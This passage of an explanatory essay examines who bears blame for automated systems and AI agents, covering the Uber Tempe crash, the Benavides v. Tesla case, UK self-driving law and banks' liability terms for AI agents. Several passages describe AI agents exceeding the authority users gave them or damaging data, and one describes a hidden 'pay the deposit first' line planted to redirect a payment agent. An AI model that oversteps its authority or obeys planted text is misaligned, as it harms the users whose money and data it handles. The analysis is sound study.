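- It was about 11 points when the stories looked like newspaper articles.
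- It was about 3 points when a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read such articles.

The effect therefore seems real but small among the general public, at least in these experiments. They left out the photographs, grieving families and press releases that come with actual crashes.

The blame assigned to the machine also depended on its partner. When a machine was driving and failed to swerve, participants rated its blame at 57 if the standby driver was human and 68 if it was another machine. Ratings were similar whether participants judged the car or the company that made it, so having a human standby driver may also reduce the blame placed on the company.

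*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) supports Awad and Levine. Observers held a person more responsible for a moral mistake if the person's teammate was an AI than if it was another human. This seems to contradict Feier and colleagues, but their delegators had stepped aside completely, whereas a standby driver or a teammate still has a job to do and can fail at it. Perhaps people blame someone less for handing a task to a machine and more for sharing it with one. That would reconcile several of the results, but not those of Ozer and colleagues, in whose experiments judges kept the final decision and still attracted no extra blame.

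*Blame Ascriptions Toward Autonomous Agents* (Killoran, 2025) found that people blamed a machine more if it seemed autonomous and inscrutable, and that reflection might reduce this blame. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) reports that participants never blamed property that acts by itself more than they blamed its owner. But it cites studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. Those studies compared a machine with a human in a different car, so they don't contradict Awad and Levine, who compared two drivers of the same car.

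How much people blame a user also depends on who else they can blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a careless developer to the story shifted blame from the user to the developer but barely changed participants' ratings of the AI. Participants rated the developer the same whether the developer had skipped safety evaluations or had run them and ignored the results for profit.

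*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports how mock jurors reassigned fault when they could no longer assign it to an AI system. The jurors first divided the fault for harms involving generative AI, and gave the AI system a share in 97 of 389 judgements. They did so in 40% of judgements in a case about a leaked manuscript, where the company that deployed the system had contributed to the harm, and in 10% in a case about a weight-loss plan, where it had not. When they had to reassign the AI system's share, they gave more of it to the user or the victim than a proportional division would have.

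Suppose a juror assigns 20% of the fault to the AI, 60% to the company and 20% to the victim. Without the AI, the same proportions would give the company 75% and the victim 25%. If the juror instead assigns 65% to the company and 35% to the victim, 10 percentage points of the company's share have shifted to the victim. Many legal systems reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault, so the victim would receive less money.

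### Agency laundering

Criminals launder money by mixing it with the takings of an honest business. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, use *agency laundering* for a similar way of hiding one's own part in a decision. Their example is a department chair who wants to abolish a subject but fears the anger of those who teach it. The chair appoints a committee, knowing exactly how its members will vote, and then tells everybody that the committee decided. On their definition, someone launders their agency if all of the following are true:

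1. They are morally responsible for some matter.
2. They make something or someone else a partial cause of what happens in it.
3. They present this other cause as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. They thereby obscure how far they caused the outcome themselves.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for something they must answer for.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the chair appoints the same committee out of a commitment to democratic decisions, the chair has to explain only the choice to appoint it, which was made openly.

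Rubel and colleagues apply the definition to the taxi company Uber. Its app predicted high fares at busy times and urged drivers to come to work, but high fares became less likely as more drivers came. Travis Kalanick, then head of Uber, said the market was setting the price. Rubel and colleagues call this laundering because Uber had designed both the pricing and the prompts. They don't object in the same way to messages telling drivers they have nearly reached their earnings target, because Uber admits that these are meant to keep people driving.

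Houston's school district used software scores to dismiss teachers and defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But pupils' progress is a poor measure of how well a particular teacher teaches, and nobody could practically check one score without recalculating all of them. The district's explanation for the dismissals was therefore misleading. Wisconsin's supreme court avoided this problem by requiring judges who use software risk scores to give independent reasons for their sentences.

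Rubel and colleagues add that claiming a responsibility gap can be a way of laundering. They imagine a toy maker that sells a learning toy without fully testing it and, when the toy knocks over a child, says that nobody could have predicted this. Even if that were true, it wouldn't explain why the company sold a toy whose behaviour it couldn't predict, which is what the parents would want to know.

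The experiments provide good evidence that people use cover when an interface offers it, as they did with the dial. Hüholt and Szech's participants also came close to the third condition when they credited AI with more moral ability once they could delegate to it. But nobody was demanding an explanation from these people, so they were mostly protecting their self-image. The evidence that laundering works on others is thin, since it rests largely on the 44 cents in Feier and colleagues' experiment.

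Awad and Levine's results suggest that a company may avoid blame more effectively by hiding behind a person than behind a machine. Rubel and colleagues anticipate this, pointing out that a company can launder its agency by giving a human a nominal part in an automated system.

### The blame people deserve

*Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) separates what people do attribute to AI systems from what they should attribute to them. All the experiments on blame measure what people do attribute. Even if most people blamed a standby driver who had no time to react, the driver would still have a good excuse.

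Awad and Levine move from one question to the other when they warn that juries will let car makers off too lightly, and suggest national safety rules instead. Their warning assumes that a maker deserves as much blame when a human driver also made a mistake as when only the machine did. That is plausible, since the machine failed in the same way in both cases. However, a company that supplied both the main and the standby driver made both mistakes, so some of the extra 11 points may be fair.

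Blame is easier to assign in the case of the dial. Among the participants who could preview what the program would report, 27% still chose the most dishonest setting. They controlled the outcome and knew what it would be, so they deserve the same blame as someone who wrote a rule that produced the false reports. Participants without a preview knew less, but they could guess roughly what "maximize profit" would do, and preferring not to find out is a poor excuse when they could easily have asked.

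A model based only on whom a machine acted for can't capture these differences. Köbis and colleagues mention a rent-setting program that took part in illegal price fixing and that its sellers had advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". One landlord might tell such a program to match the rents of named competitors, while another just switches it on to maximise income. The program acts for both landlords, but only the first requested the wrongdoing, while the second gave an instruction that allowed it. Judging the second landlord requires knowing what the program disclosed about its methods, whether the landlord could have ruled any of them out, and whether the resulting rents should have aroused suspicion.

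The people who designed the controls are also responsible for how the landlord gave the instruction. When Engelmann and colleagues changed two labels, people chose more honest settings on average, so a company that writes "maximize profit" on a dial that works by cheating has helped produce the cheating. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that make it easy to claim ignorance, and always giving people the option to do the task themselves. In both their written-instruction experiments, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future.

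The delivery robot's maker halved the distance the robot kept from pedestrians after a manager asked for faster deliveries. The manager may never have mentioned pedestrians. But if everybody in the company knew that the robots could save time only by passing people more closely, the manager should answer for the shorter distance as much as the engineer who programmed it.

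## Whether a human supervisor can carry the responsibility

A common way to keep someone responsible for a machine is to have a person watch it and step in when it makes a mistake. If the supervisor could have prevented an accident and didn't, there seems to be no responsibility gap. Cars are a good test because people have supervised automated driving on public roads for about a decade, and investigators and a jury have examined cases where the supervision failed.

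SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, which differ mainly in what they leave to the person.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Warns or briefly intervenes at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road constantly |
| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
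| 4 | Drives under certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing, under those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

Supervision matters most at Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver has to notice the car's mistakes and can't count on a warning, while a Level 3 driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over.

### How long people need to take over

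Watching a machine that nearly always works is dull, and people do it badly. Researchers call this *automation complacency*. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites evidence of it from simulated factories, air traffic control, aviation and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when they are rare, so their attention tends to fall as the machine improves.

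Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 100 hours and its supervisor catches 90% of them. One mistake then gets through every 1,000 hours. If engineers make the car ten times as reliable, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only half of its mistakes, one gets through every 2,000 hours, so the tenfold improvement in the car only halves the rate of uncaught mistakes.

A driver who has stopped watching also needs time to take back control. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over an automated car travelling at 70 mph, both when they had been monitoring it and when they had been reading a magazine. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest.

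There was no emergency, so the drivers had no reason to hurry. In the more urgent experiments that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, people took about three seconds on average. But these figures measure when drivers took control, and a person can grab a steering wheel before understanding what is on the road.

### The nearest human

After accidents with automated systems, people often blame an operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined several well-known accidents and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the system's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

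The Observer column *Moral crumple zones* applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and to the pilots of an Air France flight that crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable instruments.

To show that somebody was a moral crumple zone, one must show both that they took most of the blame and that they had too little control to deserve it. The second condition is easy to overlook when a human supervises the machine. A crash happens only if the machine makes a mistake and the supervisor fails to correct it, so every crash involves a human failure, however many other mistakes the supervisor caught. Awad and Levine found a slight tendency to blame the human more, which would add to the supervisor's share.

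### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its own driving system hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to supervise the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

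| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds back the brakes for a second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
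| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The car was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to expect them.

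Uber had programmed the one-second delay because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. It had reason to worry, since other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half. But the software gave Vasquez no alert during the delay. When the delay ended, the car still didn't brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only if it would prevent a collision, not just soften it.

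The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez spent about a third of the trip looking down. Her phone was streaming a television show, although her lawyers said she was only listening to it and looking at work messages on another phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash.

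The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, its lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These findings concern causes, since assigning blame is not part of the agency's job.

About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. They still identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. They never checked Vasquez's recordings. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and on the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

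Polk (2019), a county attorney from elsewhere in Arizona, wrote to the local county prosecutor that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Polk gave no reasons and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019).

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that such a crash was bound to happen with only one employee in the car.

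The case only partly fits Elish's description. The criminal law punished only the nearest human, but Vasquez deserved some of the blame. She knew that Uber banned phones, and she had more control than the metaphor suggests, because she could have prevented the crash by doing her job.

Treating her as the only person who deserved it is much harder to defend. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later. The alert before the crash came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help even an attentive operator. Uber had therefore made Herzberg's safety depend on a single operator noticing her without help, on a route where that operator had seen the system succeed dozens of times. The people who chose this arrangement had months to foresee what would happen.

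### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee, a customer rather than a trained employee, was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to keep watching the road. According to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025), he told the police, "I was driving, I dropped my phone, and looked down."

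Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled a separate lawsuit, but Benavides Leon's family and Angulo also sued Tesla.

In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, that the car had no defect and that the company had given extensive warnings. Tesla has also stressed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. On this view, he had taken back part of the control.

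The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's design and its incomplete warnings had also contributed to the crash. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury consider the design and the warnings. She wrote that McGee's carelessness didn't automatically make him solely responsible, especially since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Stempel (2025) reports that she also said drivers might have found it hard to learn the risks from the manual on the car's touchscreen.

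Tesla had given drivers some reason to expect too much. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention.

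On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The verdict against Tesla came to $243 million (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025). About $43 million was Tesla's third of the compensation, and the other $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, and the case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The chamber and other business groups have asked the court to reverse the verdict. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive damages have no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

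This argument treats fault for the crash and punishment as one question, but a jury can judge them separately. The percentages measure how much McGee and Tesla each contributed to one crash. Punitive damages depend on how bad a company's own conduct was, and Tesla's decisions about Autopilot applied to every car that had it. A company could therefore bear a minority of the fault for one crash and still deserve punishment for its design or advertising. This doesn't settle whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to meet Florida's standard, and the appeals court may well reduce or cancel the award.

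McGee was not a moral crumple zone either. He chose to look for his phone at 62 mph, and the jury assigned him two-thirds of the fault rather than all of it. The outcome differed from Tempe partly because a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty, while a civil jury can divide fault in percentages. Uber also paid Herzberg's family. So the nearest human seems more likely to bear all of the criminal punishment than all of the financial cost.

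### Moving responsibility along with control

British lawmakers have tried to avoid such cases by clearly separating cars that need a supervisor from cars that don't. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. According to the law firm CMS, such cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

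The person in the driver's seat of an authorised car then becomes a *user-in-charge*. In the definition quoted by the law firm SHMA, this is someone who is in a position to control the car while its self-driving feature is engaged, but is not controlling it. The Act gives users-in-charge immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives, so they commit no offence if it runs a red light. They must still be fit to drive, and they remain responsible for things like insurance.

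Responsibility for the driving moves to an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the car's manufacturer or the developer of its software. This company must keep the car up to the standard after the sale, including when its software is updated. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it gives them false safety information. Some vehicles, such as driverless taxis, will have no user-in-charge. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* explains that these will also have a licensed operator, which keeps them roadworthy and deals with breakdowns.

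Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have had this immunity. Both were supposed to be watching the road, so the Act would treat them as drivers. But it also restricts marketing that could mislead people into thinking an unauthorised car can drive itself, which might have lowered some of McGee's expectations.

Handing control back to the person is the weak point of the scheme. An authorised car may issue a *transition demand*, which tells the user-in-charge to take over within a set period. The user's immunity lasts only until the end of that period. If the period were ten seconds, a user who needed 25, like the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, would become responsible for a moving car 15 seconds before being able to drive it. A longer period would help, as would a car that stops safely when nobody responds.

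The UK government has not yet settled these details. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, its call for evidence from December 2025, includes a section on users-in-charge and transition demands. In June 2026 it published ten draft safety principles for consultation, but its *Automated Vehicles* explains that these don't cover the safety of handing back control, which other rules will address. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government is aiming for the necessary secondary legislation by the second half of 2027. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) note that the government had not listed any vehicle as automated under an earlier act from 2018 either. The immunity is therefore set out in law, but no driver has yet relied on it.

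### Meaningful human control

The British Act ties responsibility to whoever is driving, but a person can have a machine under control without driving it. In debates about autonomous weapons, many people demanded "meaningful human control" over them. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed this idea into a philosophical theory in 2018. Neither of their two conditions for such control requires a person to steer or approve each decision.

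The *tracking* condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Uber's engineers presumably wanted the car to avoid pedestrians wherever they crossed. Their software didn't respond properly to that reason when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, so it failed the condition even though Vasquez was at the wheel. A car with nobody in it could satisfy the condition if it reliably stopped for pedestrians like Herzberg.

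Under the *tracing* condition, it must be possible to trace what the machine does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be able to understand what the machine can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The two crashes differ on the tracing condition. The NTSB found that Vasquez knew how the system worked, and her job was to answer for its failures, so one can trace the crash to her as well as to Uber's managers. McGee knew that he was driving, but if he sincerely expected Autopilot to avoid the parked SUV, he misunderstood what it could do. The people at Tesla who understood Autopilot's limits satisfy the condition better than he does, which gives some support to the jury's decision to assign Tesla part of the fault.

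The theory is less helpful when people's reasons conflict. Uber's one-second delay responded to the company's wish to avoid dangerous and unnecessary braking, but gave that reason too much weight compared with Herzberg's life. That judgment requires a view about whose reasons should count and for how much, which is the same question as whom the car should act for in the proxy model. The tracing condition also doesn't determine how to divide the blame among several people, because it requires only one suitable person.

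### When a supervisor should answer

There is a good case for keeping supervisors responsible, because they can sometimes see what the machine misses. Uber's software tracked Herzberg for 5.6 seconds without identifying her as a pedestrian. In a police reconstruction, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a similarly dressed person with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. If nobody blamed supervisors for ignoring the road, more of them would ignore it, and some of the mistakes they now catch would kill people.

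Supervisors also accept a duty that other people rely on. Lifeguards spend most of the day watching people who are in no danger, so boredom is normal, but few people would excuse a lifeguard who watched television while a child drowned. Still, if the pool's managers made one lifeguard watch alone for ten hours, they would share the blame.

It is fair to hold a supervisor responsible for an accident only if they had a real chance to prevent it. The danger must have been noticeable early enough for them to understand it and act. They must have known what the machine couldn't do and had the power to stop it. Whoever set up the job must also have made it possible to stay attentive throughout. Most of these conditions held in Vasquez's case, but Uber did little to meet the last one.

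Uber's changes after the crash suggest what it could have done earlier. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four per shift, with a break after two. In Uber's simulation, the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. An operator who watched television under these conditions would deserve much more of the blame for a crash than Vasquez did.

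An attentive supervisor still can't stop a machine that acts too fast for a person to react. Even if David had been standing beside Tom when the care robot pulled Tom up, he could hardly have stopped it. But the robot had been learning this behavior for weeks, and someone who checked its speed every week might have noticed. People are better suited to supervising machines over days than over seconds. At Uber, this longer-term supervision was the managers' job. They had cameras in the cars and knew that some operators were using their phones, so they could have checked the recordings on any working day.

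## Who answers for AI agents that spend, book and speak for people

Uber's managers could watch recordings of the people who supervised its cars, but someone who hands a purchase to an AI agent often sees nothing until the receipt arrives, and may not know who else influenced the choice. Suppose a traveller asks the assistant on a travel company's website to book a cheap hotel near a conference. The travel company earns more commission from some hotels than others. Another firm made the language model behind the assistant and trained it to follow some instructions and refuse others. All three are possible principals, and if the cheapest hotel pays no commission, the assistant can't satisfy both the traveller and the travel company.

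A self-driving car also has several possible principals, but they settle most of its behaviour before the trip. An AI agent gets instructions in ordinary language from both the business and the user, often during the same task, so the model's maker has to decide beforehand whose instructions take priority.

### How model makers rank instructions

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rankings of whose instructions their models should prioritise. In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI put its own rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build products on its models, and then those of users. If a travel company tells its assistant to discuss only partner hotels and a traveller asks about others, the assistant should follow the company's instruction unless it breaks one of OpenAI's rules.

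Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has roughly the same order. Claude should treat the deploying business somewhat like an employer, whose reasonable instructions a new employee would follow without asking for reasons. But the order isn't strict, because Anthropic gives users some protections that the business can't remove.

Under the constitution, a business may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. It shouldn't manipulate them against their interests, for example by inventing urgency. Nor should it help a business break consumer protection law. The travel company could limit the assistant to partner hotels, but couldn't have it pretend that only one room was left.

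OpenAI's protections depend more on each rule's rank, which determines whether a business can change it. A business can change the default of honesty towards the user, for instance by giving the model a persona, but it cannot change the rule that the model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own. However, a travel company's wish to sell certain rooms is the company's agenda rather than the model's, so a traveller may find it hard to tell which rule applies.

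Both companies also want their models to treat text in web pages and emails as information, not instructions. This matters for agents that handle money, because a fraudster might hide the words "pay the deposit first" in a web page to direct the agent as if they were its principal.

These protections are weaker than legal rights. The two documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and training achieves this imperfectly. A traveller who ends up in an overpriced hotel can't sue on the grounds that the agent violated its constitution. But the rankings help with Millar's first question. A business that uses its higher rank to overrule a user has made the agent act for the business, and can't later claim that the agent was only following the user's wishes.

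### The banks shut agents out

In autumn 2026, American banks began to argue about who pays when a customer's agent makes a mistake. Meta had launched a personal assistant called Muse in September, and other AI companies were adding tools for managing money. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase announced on its third-quarter results call that it would block outside AI agents from client accounts until it had built its own tools to protect customers. The bank warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands.

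Citi and Bank of America also imposed limits. Citi said it did not allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, although customers could still let certain services read their account information. Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that its restriction would last while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments an AI authorises. It wanted a human to approve any money leaving an account. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that the broker Charles Schwab took the same position that week and was blocking Muse dozens of times a week.

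The banks had another reason to keep agents out. Albu describes a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that assistants could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. The average American checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings.

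Fraud is a real danger, and regulators privately welcomed the restrictions. But a bank that decides whether an agent may move a customer's savings has a conflict of interest, because those savings are a cheap source of funds for the bank. JPMorgan is building its own cash-management tool, Smart Cash. A customer who asks a bank's own assistant for a better rate faces the same problem as the traveller, because the bank loses money if the customer gets the best answer.

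### The banks rewrite their terms

In November, the banks shifted from keeping AI agents out to deciding who bears the losses if one gets in. Citi changed its terms that month, after JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens had acted, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임* (송, 2026).

In a new section of its user agreement, Citi (2026) cautions customers against using any outside AI agent with their accounts. If a customer does so, Citi will regard "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". This applies even if the agent misunderstands its instructions, does something unintended or exceeds the authority the customer gave it. The customer must monitor the agent, and Citi accepts no duty to investigate whether an action was valid, even if it contradicts the customer's instructions to the agent.

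If someone obtains the login from the agent and uses it, Citi will also treat that person's actions as authorised by the customer. A customer whose agent is hacked would therefore bear the loss, at least under the contract. The section doesn't apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises milder terms, in force since 24 November. The bank may treat requests from an outside tool "as if they came directly from you", and it reserves the right to block some tools. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, cites a Wired report that the change affects millions of customers.

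Banks have long had similar terms for human proxies. Under the May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), which predates the AI clauses, customers accept responsibility for all actions their human delegates take with an account, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this. Customers must also supervise their delegates. A defender of the new terms can fairly ask why delegating to a machine should give a customer more protection than delegating to a person.

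A customer who wants a cousin to help with their banking can have the bank give the cousin a separate username and password. The customer can then limit the cousin to viewing the account or making specified transactions, and the bank can tell which of them made a payment. An agent that uses the customer's own login can do everything the customer can do online, and its payments may look like the customer's. The bank could reduce this problem by giving agents separate, limited logins. Until it does, the customer must supervise the agent as they would a human delegate, but without the same controls.

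PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting AI agent losses to customers.

### What counts as an unauthorised transfer

Banks can't settle the matter by contract alone. Regulation E, a federal rule, limits what consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, and the statute behind it bars them from waiving those rights. The rule doesn't cover business accounts.

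Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit. If thieves steal a customer's password and she reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, she loses at most $50. If she takes longer, the limit is usually $500, though she can lose more if she fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it. Carelessness does not raise these limits. According to the official commentary, they apply even to a customer who wrote her PIN on her card.

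As an exception to the rule, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if it was made by someone the customer gave her card or login to, unless she has already told the bank that this person no longer has permission. The commentary applies the exception even when the person exceeds the permission she gave. If a customer lends her brother her card to withdraw $50 and he takes $500, she bears the whole loss.

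An AI agent is a hard case because the rule was written for people. Suppose an agent pays the wrong company. The bank can argue that the customer gave her login to the business that runs the agent, so the exception applies, as it would if she had given it to her brother. She can reply that she gave it to software, and that Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. But this reply undermines her claim, because a person other than her must initiate a transfer for it to be unauthorised. If the agent is only her instrument, the bank can say that she made the transfer herself.

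So Regulation E probably gives her little protection when the agent simply makes a mistake. It protects her much more if thieves steal the login from the agent's provider, because the thieves are people, she never gave them the login, and they had no authority to use it. Citi's terms would treat their transfers as authorised, but a bank can't turn a theft into an authorised payment by calling it one in a contract.

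Citi seems aware of the problem, since it makes customers responsible for an agent's errors "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", but its sentence about leaked logins has no such exception. Its refusal to investigate may conflict with Regulation E, which requires banks to investigate errors that consumers report, normally within ten business days. In a lawsuit, the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

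### Companies that speak through AI

Companies, like customers, might want to disown an agent acting for them. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it shows above its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Google had argued that users can check the answers themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google’s business activities".

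An ordinary search engine mostly points to what other people have written, while an AI summary rewrites their words, which Schneier compares to a newspaper's editorial choices. The court's reasoning resembles that of the Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot, but it goes a little further because Google was summarising other people's websites, not its own policies.

The ruling could be expensive if it holds. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of the summaries contained mistakes. At five trillion searches a year, that would be about 16,000 faulty summaries every second if every search produced a summary. Most mistakes are harmless, but the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario after a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

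Schneier's principle is that an AI agent is the agent of whoever deploys it, and that the law should treat it that way. This works well for Google and Air Canada, which each put an AI on their own site to speak for them. It works less well for shopping agents, such as those Visa and OpenAI plan to build together to make purchases for people. Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want. The principle doesn't settle whether the companies or the customer should pay, because the companies deploy the agent by building and running it, while the customer deploys it by sending it to buy something.

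Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, ties responsibility to instructions. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he resisted the idea that agents "break loose" and act on their own will. As Hennis (2026) summarises his remarks in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson added that when companies had described systems as acting beyond human control, later reviews of the records showed that the systems were following someone's instructions.

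Those were conference remarks, not a rule. Reuters read them as applying to the developers who instruct agents, whereas Hennis applies them to any organisation that uses one. In his example, a sales team gives an agent permission to change its customer database and asks it to merge duplicate records. The agent merges two different customers' records, and one customer's history disappears. The developer answers for the merging software if it was faulty, and the sales team answers for letting an untested instruction change the database without a review.

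This division of responsibility is sensible, but it is based on more than the instruction. The team told the agent to merge duplicates, and the agent merged records that weren't duplicates. To hold the team responsible, Hennis has to point to the access the team granted and the check it left out. The same is true of many agents' mistakes, because people use agents so that they don't have to spell out every step.

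### Whether a user's permission is enough

Companies disagree about whether an AI agent may shop on a website without the site owner's permission. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose built-in agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same permissions as the user. Amazon argued that it decides which software may enter its systems, and that Comet had disguised itself as an ordinary browser.

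In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, found that Comet probably broke computer-access laws by entering password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to stop, but the order was preliminary and rested on a prediction that Amazon would win the case. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, temporarily paused the order the same month.

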